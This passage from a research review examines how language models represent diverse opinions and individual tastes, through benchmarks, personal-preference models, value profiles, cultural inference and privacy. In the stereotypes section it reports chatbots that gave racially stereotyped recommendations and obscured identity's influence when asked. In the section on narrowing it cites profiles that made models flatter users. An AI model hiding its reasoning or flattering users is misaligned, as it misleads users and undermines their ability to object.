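| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |

On average, the models represented about four groups in ten. The top seven models' unweighted scores are too close to rank with confidence. Counting a group as represented if any of the eight models represented it gives a score of only 0.687.

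Kumar and colleagues caution that a model can at best represent majority opinion. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so on many questions their answers did not satisfy even the largest group. However, the cut-off is fairly strict, since a group with an average rating of 3.9 counts as unrepresented.

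The results also vary with the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini had the highest score (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 the lowest (0.219). On the questions about personal values, DeepSeek V3 had the highest score (0.492) and o4-mini the second lowest (0.395). A model's score on political questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it covers opinions on personal values.

To test newer models without recruiting more people, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings that participants would give. On the political questions, Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188. For the original eight models, the predictions produced much the same ranking as people's ratings, but they overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10. The difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 is much smaller than that error, so it means little, while Gemini 3 Pro's low score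 is more likely to be real.

### How many groups there are

A score like this depends on how many groups the researchers find. In OvertonBench, the number ranged from 3 to 19 across the political questions. The researchers tried many settings for each question, including different minimum group sizes, and kept the setting that separated the groups most clearly. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But the researchers formed the groups from these same votes, so some gap was inevitable.

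Each question had about 60 participants, so 19 groups would average about three people each. On universal basic income, Llama 3.3 represented one of six groups, and that group was a single person (1.7% of the participants). In the unweighted score, that person's rating counted as much as the average rating of the largest group.

Gürkan and Suchow's model is also sensitive to its settings. It found six or seven groups in the leadership ratings, depending on the analysis, but one group when the researchers removed the term for people who favour the ends of the scale, and ten when they removed the differences in competence. Because the number of groups is partly a product of the method, a developer shouldn't present it as a fact about the population.

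An analysis can miss a small group at several stages. A random sample of 60 people has about a 30% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If the method also requires at least three people per group, the chance of missing this one rises to about 88%. Even a group that is in the sample may have little effect on the usual test for consensus. Suppose 95 people share one view and five share another, with the same levels of agreement as in table $B$. The two largest eigenvalues are then 76.3 and 4.1. The first is more than 18 times the second, a higher ratio than for the four people in table $A$ who all agreed.

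Researchers could guard against some of these problems by randomly splitting their participants in half and looking for groups in each half. A viewpoint that appears in both halves is unlikely to be an accident of the method. This would not help with very small groups, which researchers can study only by recruiting more of their members.

### From opinions to tastes

Most of this evidence concerns political and social opinions, and tastes may not form groups in the same way. Political opinions often go together because parties, churches and news outlets promote several positions at once. If someone favours stricter gun laws, we can make a reasonable guess about their views on climate policy, but a dislike of coriander may tell us little about their taste in films. If tastes vary independently, the table of agreement will look like the case in which every pair agreed at 0.1, with no groups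 to find.

The studies mostly exclude questions of taste. Gürkan and Suchow excluded datasets on matters they considered fully subjective, although they included jokes. Blair and colleagues removed issues of personal lifestyle preference from their training topics. Of their 11 test datasets, the one on how far chatbots should adapt to their users is probably closest to personal preference, and accuracy on it fell from 69.7% to 65.9% after training.

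Some groups do share tastes, such as the people who liked strong sugar solutions, those who disliked them, and perhaps the DPChallenge photographers. But a group that agrees about sweetness may not agree about bitterness, so a developer may need different groups for different attributes. To test whether groups help, the developer could have a few hundred people rate the same foods or films, form groups using half of the items, and check whether the group averages predict ratings of the other half better than the overall average does. If they don't, the system will have to learn each person's taste separately.

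## Predicting what one person likes

A system that learns each person's taste separately usually has much less data than one that averages a group's ratings. It could use the person's past ratings, an interview, a written description or demographic facts such as age and gender. A steerable model needs some information of this kind before it can answer as a particular person would.

### Personal weights

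*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) uses ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to study how individuals depart from the average. In simplified form, each person has their own attribute direction, with a weight for each quality an item can have. A person can weight a quality more or less than the average rater does, or dislike a quality that the average rater likes.

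Suppose the average weights are 2 for realism and 1 for bright colour. Lena's weights are 1 and 3, and Ravi's are −1 and 1. A realistic painting in dull colours has the values (1, 0), so it scores 2 with the average weights, 1 with Lena's and −1 with Ravi's. A bright abstract painting has the values (0, 1), so it scores 1 with the average weights, 3 with Lena's and 1 with Ravi's. Lena and Ravi both prefer the abstract painting, but making it realistic would raise Lena's score to 4 and lower Ravi's to 0.

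Higashi's model summarises a new person's judgements in four numbers and uses them to predict that person's other judgements. For the attractiveness of faces, using 20 ratings per person raised the predictions' correlation with that person's remaining ratings from 0.59 to 0.62. Raters of faces differed mainly in emphasis, as Lena does. For artworks, using 100 ratings per person raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.55, and allowing for people like Ravi raised it to 0.58. On a scale from abstract to figurative art, 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the average.

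Preferences had a single peak and a continuous range that extended past zero, so these 28% were not a separate group. A method that sorted the raters into those who liked abstract art and those who disliked it would have divided that continuous range in two. The four numbers were good predictors of how much a person liked abstract art, but not of the person's age or sex.

The benefit of personal predictions also depends on the users. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, learning personal weights raised the correlation by only 0.03, compared with 0.12 in the original sample. Students whose taste in art differed from the average did not tend to differ from it in fashion or landscapes, so a service would need separate ratings for each domain.

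### Comparing sources of information

A new user has no past ratings, so a model must predict their tastes from other information. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared sources of such information about 1,052 US adults. Each person filled in surveys and talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, without seeing their answers to those questions.

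| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always give the most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts added almost nothing, much as they add little to predictions of toxicity labels. The self-descriptions did no better, perhaps because a paragraph about someone's background and personality seldom covers the survey's topics. A full two-hour interview may be unnecessary, since accuracy was still 67.1% with a random 80% of each transcript removed.

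These questions were mostly about attitudes and circumstances, so the results may not hold for taste. They did not hold for behaviour in games played for money, where interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports weaker results overall. It simulated real individuals using rich personal information, but the simulations' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's own. The two studies used different models and questions, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

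### An interview about photographs

In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested an interview about taste itself. They recruited 30 people in their twenties, 25 of them men, who each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then asked each person 35 questions in a text chat, including what stories they like in pictures and whether an image had ever given them goosebumps.

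The prediction system starts with an image network trained on many people's ratings and then on the participant's own. A language model is given the interview and photographs whose predicted ratings were badly wrong, and it proposes qualities that might explain the errors. Another model scores every photograph for each quality, and a final model combines these scores with the image network's estimate. The researchers used 255 of each person's ratings to build the system and the other 45 to test it.

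The system's predictions were wrong by 0.549 points on average. Other participants did much worse at the same task, although they had seen the person's 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. Five people made predictions for each participant, and the system beat the best of the five in 22 of 30 cases. The human predictors' errors were nearly always in the direction of their own ratings of the photographs.

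The participants rated the 45 test photographs again at least two weeks later. The system's predictions were closer to their original ratings than their new ratings were.

The interview contributed little to this result. The image network alone also beat the later ratings, with an average error of 0.561, and it beat the best human predictor equally often. The full system had an error of 0.552 without the interview, and adding the interview lowered that by only 0.003 points. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because only the version that used it was significantly better than the image network, but such a small improvement in a sample of 30 people is weak evidence for that. The full system helped more with favourites, where it reduced the image network's error by an average of 21%. That matters for recommendations, although only 59 of the 1,350 test ratings were 5s.

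### Ratings that change

The finding that a system can beat a person's later ratings sounds stranger than it is. Suppose each rating is the sum of a stable preference $t$ and a momentary variation $e$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the variations at two times are independent, then

$$\text{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = 2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{Var}(r_1 - t) = \sigma^2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two ratings. A system that knew only the stable preference would have half the squared error of the second rating, which contains a variation of its own. Even a system whose estimate of $t$ was typically off by almost $\sigma$ would win. So the result doesn't show that the system understands people's taste better than they do.

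The comparison also favoured the system in other ways. The system learned from ratings given at about the same time as the ones it had to predict, so it could pick up a person's mood or use of the scale during that period. The participants re-rated the photographs in the same session as they predicted other people's ratings, which may have influenced their answers. A harder test would have each person rate each photograph on ten different days and compare the system's prediction with the average of the ten ratings.

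*Beautiful secrets* (2022) cites earlier experiments that also found variation in people's repeated ratings of the same images, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.71. In another experiment, with 50 images, the median correlation was 0.60, and individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. If the simple model above holds, this limits any system's correlation with one set of the median person's ratings to about $\sqrt{0.60} = 0.77$, much as noise did for the arousal ratings of words. For the least consistent person, one set of ratings contains almost no stable preference to learn.

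A developer who treats one set of ratings as a fixed target will train the system partly on passing moods. Asking the person to rate some items twice would show how much of the remaining error the system could ever remove. Two sessions aren't enough to tell passing moods from a lasting change of taste, but a third a year later could be. If ratings made a year apart agree much less than ratings made two weeks apart, the person's taste has probably changed and the old profile is out of date.

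People's explanations of their choices can be unreliable too, which is a problem for interviews. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people chose the better of two AI replies. In 200 trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the replies before asking for reasons. Some participants justified the reply they had rejected. Others did not report a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of what they preferred.

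### Value profiles

Past ratings predict well but are hard for people to inspect. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compress them into a short text called a value profile. One language model, the encoder, reads some of a person's answers and writes the values that might explain them, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, the decoder, uses only this text and a new question to predict how likely the person is to give each answer.

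For example, one question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine. The decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% with a profile that stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% with one that put the collective good first.

To measure how much the text retains, the researchers trained decoders with different information and compared their cross-entropy losses on people they had not trained on. The share of information kept is

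$$\frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{answers}}}$$

where $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss with no information about the person, $L_{\text{profile}}$ the loss with the profile and $L_{\text{answers}}$ the loss with the original answers. If the losses were 0.90, 0.75 and 0.70, the profile would keep 0.15/0.20 = 75% of the information.

Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept over 70% of what the decoder could learn from the answers in all four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements. What the decoder could learn may itself be a small part of what makes a person's judgements distinctive. The moral dataset also contains no individual people. The researchers treated each value, right or duty in it as a separate "rater", which should be easier to summarise in a sentence than a person.

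Demographic facts helped significantly only with political opinions, where they predicted answers better than the profiles did because party and ideology matter so much. In the other datasets with demographic data, profiles were more informative. Combining the two usually worked best.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into a few groups that each shared one profile. With two to four groups, the shared profiles predicted answers better than the best single demographic category, even when that category divided raters into more groups. The groups largely matched ideology for political opinions, but cut across every demographic category for toxicity. Eight shared profiles worked about as well as individual ones for political opinions and toxicity. For hate speech, the shared profiles kept much less of the information, so individual profiles were more useful.

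An encoder can guess the wrong values, since several values may explain the same answers. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) avoids this by using a 57-item questionnaire in which people rate how similar they are to a described person. The researchers turn the answers into scores for 19 values, each relative to the respondent's own average. But neither approach was designed for tastes, and someone's views on liberty may reveal little about whether they like abstract paintings.

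### Whose taste a model assumes

A model that knows nothing about a user still gives an answer, and that answer will suit some people better than others. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models that handle images and text, using 31,220 photographs and the judgements of 438 people. The models judged each photograph's technical quality (perception), its appeal (assessment) and the emotion it evoked (empathy). The researchers then checked which group's answers each model matched most closely, first without any identity in the prompt and then with one. The table shows which group was most often the closest match and how many models matched it.

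| Task | Gender, no identity given | Gender, identity given | Age, no identity given | Age, identity given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Women (17) | Women (15) | 22–25 (12) | 22–25 (10) |
| Assessment | Women (17) | Women (14) | 22–25 (17) | 22–25 (15) |
| Empathy | Women (17) | Men (17) | 18–21 (8) | 30–34 (8) |

In the assessment task, 17 of the 19 models were also closest to people with a university education. The researchers compared gender, age and education separately, but the counts imply that at least 13 models were closest to women, 22- to 25-year-olds and university-educated people in all three comparisons.

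The counts don't show how large the differences were. A group whose answers are near the overall average would also be closest to any model that gives middling answers, whatever its training data. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may have different defaults.

Adding an identity did not reliably help. In the empathy task, naming the gender reduced the match with women's answers in 13 of the 15 models with reported figures and improved the match with men's in nine. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, similarity to women's answers fell by 0.38, while similarity to men's rose by 0.03. But in ten models, the changes for men and women differed by less than 0.03, so the switch from women to men in the table often reflects a small shift.

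### Recognising a user's culture without using it

Users often reveal things about themselves without stating them. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) uses conversations written to hint at a user's country, for example by mentioning a French shop or phone number. The user then asks about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. A good answer would use Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American.

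After one hint, the best models named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two they were almost always right. But they were much less reliable at choosing the local unit. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap for the larger models, so these models had the necessary knowledge but did not combine it unprompted.

Whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening" has no correct answer, so for such words Miao and colleagues measured how often a model's answer varied with the user's country. Answers varied more as hints accumulated, so the models did use the hints to some extent. But in three of the larger models, adding cultural information to a neutral conversation changed fewer than 10% of the answers on average. The researchers did not ask people from each country what they would say, so the changes may not match local usage.

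### Stereotypes

A model can fairly safely infer a user's background to choose units, because almost everyone in France uses Celsius, but doing the same to predict taste invites stereotypes. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. When users asked, the chatbots' answers obscured the influence of identity, which made it hard for users to object.

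How a user reveals their identity also changes the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six ways of signalling the same characteristics, including conversations written by people, and found that their effects were inconsistent. If a model responds differently to two signs that a user is an older woman, it can't be tracking what older women want.

Some differences between groups are real, and ignoring them would make recommendations worse for some users. But a system can often learn a person's preferences directly, without using group membership. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with predictions based only on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a short self-description matched these demographic predictions more closely than they matched the actual person, by 15.6 percentage points. Simulations based on survey answers and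 an interview matched the person more closely, by 3.6 points. *ExpertIVS* (2026) found that when a model had a detailed account of someone's values, removing demographic facts lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 90.5%.

### Privacy

More detailed information about a person reduces stereotyping but exposes more of their life. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that personalisation depends on inferring things about users from their conversations, and that those inferences can reveal more than users expect. Someone who rates photographs to improve a wallpaper app may not want the company to keep a description of their values.

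Ratings of taste may reveal less about a person's demographics than conversations do, since Higashi's four numbers barely encoded age or sex. Descriptions of values reveal somewhat more. In *ExpertIVS*, a model given only such descriptions inferred demographic answers with 39.5% accuracy in Kenya and 59.2% in the United Kingdom. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would be to guess each country's most common answers.

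A system can also keep the profile on the user's device. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), a large model on a company's server drafts text without access to the profile, and a small model on the device adapts the draft. This improved personalisation while revealing little more than the user's request did. The request alone still revealed a good deal, so the method can't protect someone who asks about a private matter. People can read value profiles, so a service could let users correct or delete a line before the system uses it.

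### Narrower choices and a common standard

A system that predicts someone's taste accurately may keep showing them the same kind of thing. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that user profiles and stored memories worsened a measure of this narrowing by 41.7% on average and also made the models flatter users more. In *PersonaAct* (2026), simulated users opened new accounts on the Chinese video site Bilibili, and the videos recommended to them became less varied as they kept watching.

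Giving users control is only a partial remedy. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, showed news readers the political interests a system had inferred for them and let readers change them. This helped people notice that they were in a filter bubble. Many then moved their settings from an extreme to the centre, but the articles they received became less politically diverse.

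A model without personal information can also limit variety, because it may recommend the same life-changing book to almost everyone. Personalisation could therefore reduce the variety each person sees while increasing the variety across all users, and a developer should measure both. Including a few items whose ratings the system predicts with low confidence would widen a person's choices, and the person's actual ratings would help show whether their taste had changed.

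Personal scores could also leave people without the common ground they need to talk to one another. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) warns of this for people who see only personalised views, but offers no data. The problem is probably worse for some subjects than for others. Higashi's face raters mostly valued the same qualities and differed in emphasis, so their personal scores would still share a standard, whereas some of the art raters wanted opposite things.

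A film service could show a user both a film's average rating, say 4.2, and the rating that user would probably give it, say 2.5. The user could then see whose opinion each score represents and that their own taste is unusual. But a photography contest needs one winner, and personal predictions can't determine how much each person's taste should count in choosing it.
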